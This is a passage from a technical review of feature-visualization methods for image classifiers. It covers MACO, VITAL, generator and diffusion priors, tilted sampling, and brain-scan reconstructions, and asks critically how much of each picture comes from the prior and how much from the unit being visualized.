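With MACO, we can state part of the prior's contribution exactly. Every MACO picture has the same overall contrast and the same average correlation between pixels at each distance and direction, because the fixed frequency strengths determine both. For a linear unit, the search copies the phases of the weights and discards their strengths. The weights of a unit that reads a single pixel have the same phases as those of a unit that adds up a broad patch with Gaussian weights, so without the transformations the two units get identical pictures. MACO can't show how fine a pattern such units respond to.

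The random crops may also encourage repetition. They cover about a quarter of the image on average, so an image scores well only if most of its quarters activate the unit. An image with a shark in every part will score higher than one with a single shark in the middle. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows many repeated patterns in MACO's images of classes, and the crops could be one cause. Varying the crop size while keeping the unit fixed would test this.

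Fel and colleagues scored 500 pictures per network in three ways. A plausibility score measures how far a picture lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID, a common measure of realism, compares the features of all the pictures with those of photographs. Transferability is the share of pictures that other classifiers label correctly. For the vision transformer, the results were:

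| Method | Distance from photographs (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Correct labels from six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's Fourier method | 1,817 | 258 | 25–62% |
| MACO | 1,097 | 242 | 48–84% |

Plausibility and FID both score images higher when they resemble photographs, and MACO builds in that resemblance. Fel and colleagues left generators out of the comparison because a learned prior would inevitably do well. The same objection applies to MACO, though less strongly. Images with the frequency strengths of natural photographs but random phases would provide a null baseline.

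A high transferability score is harder to get from the prior alone, because random phases would give the other classifiers no information about the class. A correct label therefore requires information from the network. But pictures also score lower for showing features that only the visualized network responds to, which may be just what an analyst wants to find. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal such quirks, and would then score worse. They also tested whether the pictures helped people predict a network's responses, which doesn't directly reward realism.

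### Matching the features of photographs

VITAL replaces the goal of high activation. Görgün and colleagues collect reference photographs and search for an image whose activations, in each channel of several layers, are distributed similarly to those of the photographs.

Suppose a channel that responds to dog faces has activations of 3, 4, 5 and 6 at four positions in the picture, while the typical sorted values in the photographs are 0, 0, 1 and 6. VITAL pairs the values by rank and penalizes the squared differences. This pushes three of the four activations down, so the picture should contain one dog face instead of four. VITAL also adds small penalties on total variation and the magnitude of pixel values.

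For a class output, VITAL uses random training photographs of that class as references. In its basic form, the method's objective does not include the activation of the class output, so scrambling the weights leading to the "gorilla" output would not change its picture. By the substitution test, the picture contains nothing from that unit, although it does depend on the network's earlier layers. For units inside the network, the pictures do depend on the unit, because the references are the image patches that activate it most and VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit.

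Görgün and colleagues tested class pictures on five networks. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that maximizes the class output while matching feature statistics.

| Pictures | Correct labels from ResNet50 | FID (lower is better) | Correct labels from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
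| Olah's Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

Görgün and colleagues note that FID is aligned with their objective, and here it uses features from the same network that VITAL matched. CLIP is independent of ResNet50, but its scores still depend on the prior, so a method that returned one of the reference photographs would score about 69 per cent without revealing anything about the unit. On one vision transformer, VITAL's pictures scored higher than the photographs, by 68.2 to 64.8 per cent. ResNet50's own labels are more informative for VITAL. Its objective did not include the class output, so the labels show that matching the features was enough to produce the right label.

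A study with 58 people has a similar weakness. Participants rated how well a picture fitted a class name and how well it matched the image crops that most activate a unit, and they also described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and on the last one the median similarity between people's descriptions and the class name was more than 0.2 higher than for other methods. But VITAL makes its pictures of inner units from highly activating patches, so resembling its source material raises its score on the second task. A photograph would probably do well on all three tasks.

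In Görgün and colleagues' experiments, ResNet50 correctly labelled only 29 per cent of the pictures that MACO had made to activate ResNet50's outputs. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, six other classifiers correctly labelled between 82 and 97 per cent of the pictures that MACO had made for a closely related network. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the pictures caused ResNet50's errors. The two teams also used different image sizes and networks, so some of the gap between MACO and VITAL may come from how each team ran MACO.

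### Does a prior only select?

If static activates a unit, that is a real fact about the unit, but it may not be a helpful one. People use classifiers on photographs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that training leaves a network's behaviour on other images essentially unspecified. On this view, a prior selects images that resemble the network's usual inputs from the enormous set that activate the unit. The network still produces the activation, which anyone can check by running the selected image through it.

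The rules also seem too simple to account for much of the structure in the images. Yosinski and colleagues obtained beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, although blurring and clipping contain no information about how a beetle's parts fit together. They conclude that a classifier's weights encode not only the details that distinguish one class from another, such as a jaguar's spots, but also, to some extent, other features, such as its four legs. In another case, the nine training images that most activated a channel contained dogs and no flowers, but the optimized images partly showed flowers, and the channel responded to flowers in a live test.

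The static may even misrepresent what a unit detects. Yosinski and colleagues found that the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. They tentatively suggest that the next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both, and that these weights then amplify fine patterns in the gradient. If so, the static partly reflects a correction for how little fine detail photographs contain. A prior based on natural images would undo that correction, just as averaging correlated noise turned an ideal observer's template back into the target.

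Because these pictures need a prior, Offert instead recommends avoiding single images as representations of a network's internal states. The regularizer makes a picture legible by expressing the unit's response in terms of natural images, so the picture will look like an object or a mixture of objects even if the response matches no concept that people have. Its legibility therefore tells us little about whether the unit represents something a person would recognize.

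Offert's main example is less convincing. Gabriel Goh used a generator to visualize a network that Yahoo had trained to detect pornography. The pictures for "not pornographic" showed hills and streams, even though that category isn't a kind of scene. Offert attributes this to the negative examples in the training data. If that is right, the hills and streams come from the network, and the visualization has revealed a real bias.

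A later essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, better supports Offert's conclusion. It notes that researchers keep a change to the method when it makes the pictures more intelligible. Yosinski and colleagues' choice of four settings from 300 is a clear example. This is a reasonable way to explore a network, but pictures from methods chosen for intelligibility can't confirm that networks learn intelligible features. The essay also warns against assuming that classifiers ignore fine patterns in ordinary photographs. If classifiers use these patterns, a prior that removes them hides part of how the network works on its normal inputs.

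Both sides can be right, because a real activation does not show which part of the picture causes it. Where changes to the picture don't affect the unit's activation, the prior determines what appears, as when a linear unit that depended on one pixel produced a broad hump. Selection also lowers the activation. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, MACO's pictures raised the class output to about 5 on average with random crops and noise, and to 11.7 without them. To check directly which part of a finished picture causes the activation, one could blur the picture until only its legible, coarse structure remains and measure the activation again. If the activation stays high, the legible structure causes much of it, whereas a collapse would mean that it came from fine patterns that viewers ignore.

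### Regularizing the network instead

Visualizations of networks that resist adversarial examples show less static, even with little regularization. The usual way to make such a network is adversarial training, which finds the small change to each training image that most harms the network's answer, then trains the network on the changed image.

A linear unit shows what this can do to a template. Suppose the unit has to separate two classes whose average images differ by s, in Gaussian noise with covariance C. An attacker may add any pattern of length up to ε to each image. The worst pattern points directly against the weights and shifts the unit's output by ε‖w‖. The weights that classify best under this attack are proportional to

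(C + κI)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix and κ grows with ε. Without attacks κ is zero, and the result is the ideal observer's template, C⁻¹s. As the attacks approach the largest size at which the classes can still be separated, the template approaches s itself.

In the five-pixel example, where s was a single bright pixel, the negative weights beside the middle weight start at 49 per cent of its size. They fall to 23 per cent when κ equals the variance of a pixel, and to 6 per cent when κ is ten times that variance. If an analyst then maximizes the unit with only a penalty on overall size, the resulting image will show the weights accurately and look like the target.

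With a robust network, the assumption has moved into training, where someone had to decide which changes to an image should not matter. It no longer distorts the picture for an analyst studying the robust network. The same search on an ordinary network produces static, so the absence of static is a property of the robust network. The picture is much weaker evidence about the ordinary network, which has different weights. An analyst who trained a robust copy to get clearer pictures would therefore be replacing the network they wanted to explain.

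### Defaults in recent papers

Researchers now often use these methods as standard tools. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) apply a Fourier parameterization with random transformations to four networks, for 1,000 steps per picture. They interpret differences between the pictures as differences between the networks. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, produces repeated motifs, which they take as a sign that it relies on local features. A vision transformer produces diffuse, abstract pictures, which they attribute to its global processing.

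However, the same settings do not constrain every network equally. Fel and colleagues found that this kind of parameterization fails on vision transformers in particular, while VITAL produced clear images of objects from larger vision transformers. The diffuse pictures may therefore result from the prior failing on that architecture. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of steps and a second prior would show which differences persist.

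In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) find the six neurons or sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to a classifier's decision, use MACO to make a picture that activates them, and use CLIP to find phrases that match the picture, such as "whisker spots" for a cat. They write that MACO keeps the picture within the distribution of natural images. But MACO fixes only the strengths of the frequencies, and an image with natural strengths and random phases looks like cloudy texture.

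A picture passes the check if the classifier gives it the same label as the original photograph. For a vision transformer, 99 per cent of pictures passed with sparse-autoencoder features and 11 per cent without them. The difference shows that the choice of units matters a great deal. The check can't validate the prior, because unregularized static can also pass, as the "bell pepper" image did.

*SALVE* describes its activation-maximization pictures as a validation of sparse-autoencoder features. The picture for one feature shows round objects with the texture of a golf ball emerging from noise. In a separate test that used no pictures, editing the weights to suppress a "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and left other classes largely unaffected. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature to recognize churches, but that evidence doesn't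 depend on what the feature's picture looks like.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) train pairs of probes that would suit a substitution test. The first probe in each pair is a simple classifier trained to find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "horse". The second is trained using only images without horses that the first mistook for horses. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the first, so both rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. An analyst could visualize both directions with the same prior. If a horse appeared in both pictures, the horse in the first would be poor evidence that the first probe had found the concept itself.

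## Image generators used as priors

A generator is a model trained on photographs to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If its training photographs included gorillas, it can produce an image of a gorilla without any information from the network being studied, which a hand-written regularizer can't do. Generators give the most realistic feature visualizations, but the realism is not evidence about the unit being visualized.

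### Searching over codes

Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the code z. If G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z, the search maximizes

s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

with both networks fixed. As with a Fourier parameterization, the change of coordinates alters each step. If the matrix J records how much each pixel changes with each number in the code, a small step changes the picture by ηJJᵀ∇s, leaving the penalty aside. Any part of the unit's gradient that the generator can't draw has no effect on the picture.

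Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that reconstructs photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. The generator's input, called a code, has about 4,000 numbers, far fewer than the image. Generators that worked from earlier layers filled the pictures with repeated fragments, while those that worked from late layers produced single coherent objects, perhaps because each number in a late-layer code affects the whole image. So whether a picture shows one robin or four depends partly on which layer the generator inverts. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit.

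One experiment tested whether the pictures reflected the units or the generator. It used three networks, each trained on 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered versions. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rejoined in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. Units trained on altered photographs gave pictures with cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail respectively. The generator was the same throughout, so these differences must have come from the units.

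This is less informative about ordinary units. Even if a unit's activation didn't depend on how a bird's parts were arranged, the picture would probably still show a whole bird, because the generator usually draws whole birds. A unit trained on an even mix of whole and cut-up birds would test this. If its pictures nearly always showed whole birds, the wholeness would come from the generator.

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues partly answers the objection. The pictures for "school bus" rarely showed a complete bus in a standard view, and only 2 per cent of the training photographs did. They moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new network. The pictures for the new class's unit showed complete buses with wheels and windows, while those for the unit trained on the remaining photographs still didn't. The generator could therefore draw a complete bus, but it didn't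 impose one on every unit that responded to buses.

The generator drew human and animal faces poorly, so a picture without a face is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to faces. Its pictures were also less clear for networks with a different architecture from CaffeNet's.

### From one picture to many

The method kept returning the same composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, every run gave a similar close-up against a green background, although photographs of cardoons vary far more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, sought more variety with a step that has three parts:

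x → x + ε₁ × gradient of log p(x) + ε₂ × gradient of log p(class | x) + noise of size ε₃

The three parts of the step move the image towards a more typical one, towards the class, and in a random direction. Gradient ascent without a regularizer sets ε₁ and ε₃ to zero, which removes the first and third parts. Shrinking the pixels is equivalent to using a Gaussian p(x) and no noise. In the version that worked best, the step changes the generator's input code instead of the pixels, and the prior is learned. A network removes noise from the code, and the direction of its correction approximates the gradient of log p.

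With suitable values of ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, repeated steps would draw samples from the prior times the class probability. But the best images came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Noise that small has almost no effect, so the procedure is close to ordinary gradient ascent. The share of images that contain a given object therefore doesn't measure how probable that object is. The images were still much more varied. For a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

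### Steering a diffusion model with words

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often guided by a text prompt. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) search over the numbers that the model converts a prompt into, so the result need not correspond to actual words. They draw new starting noise at every step of the search, so the search raises the unit's average activation over many images.

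For CaffeNet's "bee" output, Pennisi and colleagues' method produced flowers without bees, while the 2016 generator produced bees. For "dog sled", their method produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled. They argue that the older generator hides the network's reliance on flowers because it can produce only the kinds of image it was trained on. That may be right, but the bees and the flowers without bees each appeared with only one of the two priors, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which image describes the unit better. Their search also sometimes gets stuck at a local maximum. Measuring the unit's response to photographs of flowers without bees, and of bees without flowers, would test the reliance on flowers more directly.

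The analyst can also fix the first words of the prompt, for example "a texture of". The picture will then tend to show a texture no matter which unit the search maximizes.

Pennisi and colleagues ran one test with a known answer. They trained a network to classify people by age, using photographs in which each age group was associated with a particular ethnicity. The generated images showed that association.

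*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, a diffusion model generates images from that sentence, and the search adjusts an extra input to the language model until the images strongly activate the unit. Even when the search started from misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, it found features relevant to the right class.

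They also included a useful baseline of images generated from the class name alone, without access to the classifier. The comparison covered 15 classes for which the classifier relies on features of the object and 15 for which it relies on incidental features such as the background. The table shows how many of 100 images, on average, activated the target class.

| Prompt | Features of the object | Incidental features |
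|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| Caption of a DiffExplainer picture | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| Words optimized by DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For classes where the classifier relies on the object, optimizing the words added almost nothing. Images made from the name "tiger" activate a tiger output because the diffusion model can draw tigers, so high activation doesn't show that the search revealed anything about the classifier. The 20 extra images for the other classes are better evidence that it did, but results varied widely between classes. The standard error of the 20-image difference would be about 13 if the two prompts had been tested on separate sets of 15 classes, and it is probably smaller because both were tested on the same classes.

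### The distribution closest to the prior

Zhou and colleagues argue that the answer to what a unit responds to should be a distribution of images. Theirs is the reweighted image model from which they draw samples:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where p is the prior and Z(β), the average of exp(βs(x)) under the prior, makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the prior at β = 0 and tilts away from it as β rises.

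They measure how far a distribution q is from the prior p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images x drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q concentrates on images that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Among all distributions whose average activation is at least m, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the prior. To see why, choose β so that the average activation under q is exactly m, and let r be any competitor. The formula for q gives log(q/p) = βs − log Z, and therefore

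KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β × (average of s under r) − log Z

The first term on the right can't be negative, and the average of s under r is at least m, so the total is at least βm − log Z. This is the divergence of q, and only q reaches it.

A hard cutoff moves the distribution of images further from the prior than tilting does for the same average activation. Suppose a unit's activation follows a bell curve under the prior, and an analyst keeps only images whose activation is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The kept images average 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, and their distribution is 6.6 nats from the prior. Tilting reaches the same average at 5.4 nats.

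Zhou and colleagues find two more problems with cutoffs: most images that pass only barely do, and a small change in the cutoff removes some images entirely. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, they raised the target activation from 7 to 7.08. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distribution with a cutoff changed by 0.035 and the tilted distribution by 0.019. The tilted distribution was therefore more stable, but neither changed much.

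One objection to activation maximization is that the peak of a distribution may look nothing like its samples. In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the peak is at zero, but nearly all samples lie about √1,000 away from it. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance of the peak is below e⁻¹⁴⁰. The peak can still be informative. For a linear unit and a Gaussian prior, it is also the average of all the samples, and it shows the unit's effect more clearly than any single sample does.

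Prompts limit the search to images that some prompt can produce, which may exclude a unit's preferred patterns if they are hard to put into words. For one sparse-autoencoder feature, the best DEXTER picture reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. But DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on the same feature, slightly more than Zhou and colleagues' own method. They criticize DiffExplainer instead for the content of its pictures, which often differs from that of both the top-activating photographs and the pictures from other methods.

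### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw samples by modifying an ordinary diffusion model. At each step, the modified model estimates the finished image, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation at that estimate, and shifts the image along that gradient. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples from q. The ideal version needs a correction that nobody can generally calculate, so the practical version is an approximation. The practical version also stops shifting the image along the gradient once the activation passes a set limit.

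They tested it on 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on one layer of DINOv3, a vision network that Meta trained without labels. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column is the average rating, from 1 to 4, that four people gave for how clearly four pictures shared a concept.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People's rating |
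|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Tilted sampling, ImageNet prior | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Tilted sampling, prior trained only on faces | – | 0.48 | 6.7 | – |

The quality measures give little information about the units. A prior trained only on faces scored better than MACO on both, although there is no reason to think that 100 random features mostly respond to faces. Unguided samples from the diffusion model would be a suitable null baseline, and they might score just as well.

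The ratings are better evidence, because four unguided samples would rarely share a concept. The averages in the paper's main results, 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, match those computed from only three of the four raters. The table above uses all four, which reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer but leaves tilted sampling well ahead. All four raters preferred tilted sampling to MACO, but by very different margins: one gave them 2.90 and 2.77, another 3.57 and 1.02. The pictures could also clearly share a concept that isn't the one the feature responds to, so it would help to have people match each set of pictures to the photographs that most activate the same feature.

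Zhou and colleagues also used the same sampler to compare neurons with features. The language model GPT-5.4 rated pictures of 100 random neurons 2.24 on average, compared with 2.90 for pictures of 100 features. Since the prior was the same, the difference probably comes from the units, although the same guidance may not affect neurons and features equally.

### What the divergence measures

The divergence KL(q‖p) can serve as a measure of how far a unit has moved the pictures from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with covariance C and a linear unit with weights w, the tilted distribution is also Gaussian with covariance C, and its mean is βCw, the same distorted template that averaging correlated noise produces. The divergence is

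KL(q‖p) = β² (w·Cw) / 2

For the five-pixel unit with weights (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, w·Cw is 0.88. The divergence is therefore 0.44 nats at β = 1 and 1.76 nats at β = 2.

In a real network, log Z is hard to calculate directly, but its slope with respect to β is the average activation. An analyst could draw samples at a series of values from zero to β, plot the average activation m against β, and calculate

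KL(q‖p) = βm − (area under the curve)

For the five-pixel unit at β = 1, this gives 0.88 − 0.44 = 0.44 again. The method needs samples that follow q, which approximate guidance doesn't guarantee. Zhou and colleagues instead used KID, which measures the distance between two sets of images. For one feature, KID was 0.32 without guidance and rose to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 as the average activation rose to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2.

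Neither number shows which visible details the unit caused. For a linear unit, the divergence depends only on how many standard deviations the average activation has risen. A unit that depends only on the middle pixel also reaches 0.44 nats, at β = 0.94, although its picture is a broad hump and not a narrow spot. The divergence does limit how much more common a detail can become. If a detail appears in 10 per cent of images from the prior, a tilt of 0.44 nats can raise its share to at most 47 per cent.

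An analyst has to compare many samples from q with many from p to find the details themselves. At β = 1, the five-pixel unit raises the middle pixel's average by 0.40, but individual samples vary with a standard deviation of 1. It therefore takes 25 samples for the middle pixel's average to be two standard errors above zero. The pixels on either side average only −0.04, so it takes 2,500 samples for their averages to be two standard errors below zero.

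Testing for recognizable objects takes fewer samples, but still more than the four that Zhou and colleagues showed their raters. If dogs appeared in 10 per cent of unguided images and 30 per cent of guided ones, an analyst would need about 62 images of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Generating the guided images would take about an hour and 40 minutes per unit at the 96 seconds per image that Zhou and colleagues report.

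Even a reliable difference doesn't establish the cause. Grass may become more common only because the prior puts lawn mowers on grass. To check, the analyst still has to edit out the grass and measure the activation again, as with the bird on the branch.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that a feature's activation only loosely constrains the picture. When they added a second objective that rewarded images for matching a prompt about a shark, the content of the pictures changed markedly while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The strength of the tilt also matters. For another feature, weaker activations gave green surfaces with lines like those on a tennis court, while the strongest gave a tennis ball in varied surroundings, so an analyst who looked only at the strongest activations would have missed the court.

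### Faces that people have in mind

Generators can also replace the noise in reverse correlation. When participants choose between faces covered in pixel noise, the resulting pictures are blurry. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) instead uses StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces. Moving its code in certain directions makes a face look older or more masculine. Earlier researchers had found such directions for 34 judgments, using over a million ratings from more than 4,150 people. Albohn and colleagues wanted to model what an individual considers trustworthy, masculine or feminine, and to show it at several intensities.

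Random answers would still produce a convincing person, as they would with a base face, so these pictures also need a null baseline made from shuffled answers. Correlations the generator learned can also affect the pictures. For example, if the more feminine faces in its training photographs also smiled more, a direction estimated from judgments of femininity could add a smile that the participant wasn't looking for.

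Some evidence suggests that the pictures reflect the participants. Different people's pictures were much more alike for masculinity and femininity than for trustworthiness. Albohn and colleagues found the same pattern when 99 people rated 120 photographs of real faces. Differences between faces that the raters agreed on accounted for about 60 per cent of the reliable variation in masculinity and femininity ratings, but less than 4 per cent for trustworthiness. StyleGAN played no part in those ratings, so it can't have produced the pattern there. However, the ratings support only the overall amount of agreement, not the details of any one person's picture. Asking people to recover a memorized face, as Ueda did with noise, would test those details.

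### Pictures from brain scans

An image reconstructed from brain activity can be checked against the image the person saw. A person looks at a photograph in a scanner, a statistical model translates the brain activity into image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods, both using diffusion models guided by text features, and compared them with an older method that optimizes an image to match features predicted from brain activity.

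All three methods did well on the dataset originally used with the diffusion methods. On another dataset, whose test images came from different categories than the training images, the diffusion methods still gave realistic pictures, but often of the wrong thing. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes or objects. The older method gave faithful results on both.

Shirakawa and colleagues then removed the information from the brain data by shuffling the values of each voxel, a small volume of brain, across the test images. They generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the one most similar to it, as the published study of one of the methods had done to choose its examples. The results still looked convincing. If each random picture had a one-in-five chance of resembling the photograph, the best of five would resemble it 67 per cent of the time. The published study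 of the other method had not selected pictures this way, and a later report showed three of five pictures chosen at random, a practice Shirakawa and colleagues consider fairer.

The training set also contributes to the problem, even before the generator is used. The photographs in the original dataset fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes or tennis, and the test photographs closely resemble the training ones. When the researchers left a whole group out of training, the features predicted for its photographs moved towards other groups, and often none landed in the right one. With the kind of regression these methods use, every prediction is a weighted sum of features from the training images, so the training set acts as a prior too.

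The generator also adds error. Even when given a photograph's true features, which removes any error from the scanner and the translation, the diffusion methods produced the right kind of scene but not one that looked like the photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic reconstructions are mostly a mixture of classification into familiar categories and invention by the generator.

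They checked whether the predicted features were closer to the test photograph's true features than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. For the text-related features, this was true almost 0 per cent of the time. But the result would also be near zero if the brain data revealed only that a photograph showed a giraffe on the left, because the training set contains so many giraffes. The result rules out precise identification, but some real information about category and layout may remain.

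The more common test compares each prediction with the true photograph and one other, which is far too easy. With 40 equally common categories, a method that recovers only the category would pass 98.75 per cent of the time. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) compares such tests by how much passing raises the odds that a reconstruction is genuine. In its example, a genuine reconstruction passes a hard identification test among 100 candidates with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, so passing multiplies the odds by 90. If a spurious reconstruction has an even chance of passing a two-way test, passing can at most double the odds. Realism is no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine, because a diffusion model makes genuine and spurious ones equally realistic.

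*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined images from brain signals, reports that as the signal weakens, the output approaches the generator's typical picture for the category the method has inferred, while staying just as realistic. The review proposes a control that runs the same procedure on a signal containing no information. In feature visualization, an analyst can do the same by scrambling the weights that lead into a unit and repeating the search with the same generator.

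## Do networks process visualizations as they process photographs?

A unit late in a network depends on many earlier units, so two images can activate it equally strongly even when their earlier activations have little in common. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an extreme example using an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that images with similar content get similar lists. A white canvas with sparse marks can produce a list close to that of a chosen photograph. But when the researchers gradually blended the marked canvas into the photograph, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering.

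A linear unit couldn't behave this way, because its activation for a blend always lies between its activations for the two images. The drop suggests that the marks and the photograph produce the similarity in different ways. Blends of two photographs with the same content would be a useful baseline, since blending alone makes an image unlike an ordinary photograph.

Feature visualizations might also be processed along different paths in the network from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that people can build networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their behavior on ordinary images. They then tested whether an ordinary network processes visualizations and photographs alike.

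### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied the output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because the class each unit should respond to is known. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with Olah's method. They ran the visualizations and photographs through the network and compared the resulting activations at each layer using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of a layer's activations for one image matches the ranking for another.

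To put the layers on a common scale, they calculated

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, s the average between photographs of the same class, and d the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

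The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges. But the low scores extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, where a picture of a cat should have something in common with photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

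They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would score this low by recalculating s and d with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Even in that set, photographs of the same kind of object resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although visualizations may be much more unusual than any of these photographs.

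### What a score near zero leaves open

A cat visualization activates the cat unit and a photograph of an airplane doesn't, even if both score 0 in an early layer. Since each layer gets its information from earlier layers, something in the early activations must distinguish the visualization from the airplane. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every activation in the layer equally, whether or not it affects the cat unit.

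Suppose 20 of a layer's 500 channels provide the evidence for a cat, and a visualization activates those 20 exactly as photographs do. If the visualization has a strange background, the other 480 channels could still keep the similarity score near 0. Weighting each channel by its effect on the cat unit would show whether the evidence itself differs.

Layout also affects the score, because the correlation compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. Photographs often have one object near the middle, while a visualization may repeat an eye or a patch of fur all over the image. The score would then be low even if the network detected the same eyes and fur in both. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would remove this effect.

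The scale is also less precise in layers where photographs of the same class are only slightly more similar to one another than photographs of different classes are. If s and d differ by 0.02, an error of 0.005 in v changes the score by 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01.

The rise in the last third is weaker evidence of natural processing than it may seem. The search maximizes the class output, so it directly favours late activations that support the class. Geirhos and colleagues note that similar activations in late layers can result from different paths.

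### Separating the prior from the maximization

Even if the low scores reflect a real difference in processing, they don't show what causes it. The prior may add unnatural content or be too weak to remove the unnatural content that activates the unit. Pushing the activation to an extreme may also produce unusual images regardless of the prior. Zhou and colleagues likewise list artifacts of regularization separately from the mismatch between a distribution's peak and its typical samples.

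An experiment could distinguish these causes by keeping the unit fixed and changing the prior and the target activation independently.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior adds unnatural content | Score images made from the prior alone | Scores well below 0 |
| The prior is too weak | Strengthen the prior at the same activation | The score rises |
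| The activation is too extreme | Lower the activation under the same prior | The score rises |

Images made from the prior alone have no class, so they should score about 0 if the network processes them like unrelated photographs. Scoring such images would be a good test of MACO. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), MACO's fixed frequency strengths ensure that its visualizations "lie in the space of natural images". If so, images with those strengths and random phases should not score far below 0.

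Visualizations don't always reach extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues found that they usually activate units much more than photographs do. But when Görgün and colleagues visualized 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, the images from MACO and Olah's method activated the neurons less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Extreme activation therefore can't explain unnatural processing of images like these.

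When the prior is a diffusion model, the experiment needs another baseline. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared photographs of scenes with generated images of the same content. They labelled neurons in the last hidden layer of a classifier with the objects that activate them. For neurons whose labels matched objects in the photograph, the photograph gave the higher activation in 66 per cent of comparisons with images generated from a text description, and in 74 per cent of comparisons with images generated from the photograph itself.

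The gap was larger, at 96 and 92 per cent, for neurons that the photograph activated especially strongly. But choosing neurons this way favours the photograph, so a second photograph of the same scene would probably have lost most of these comparisons too.

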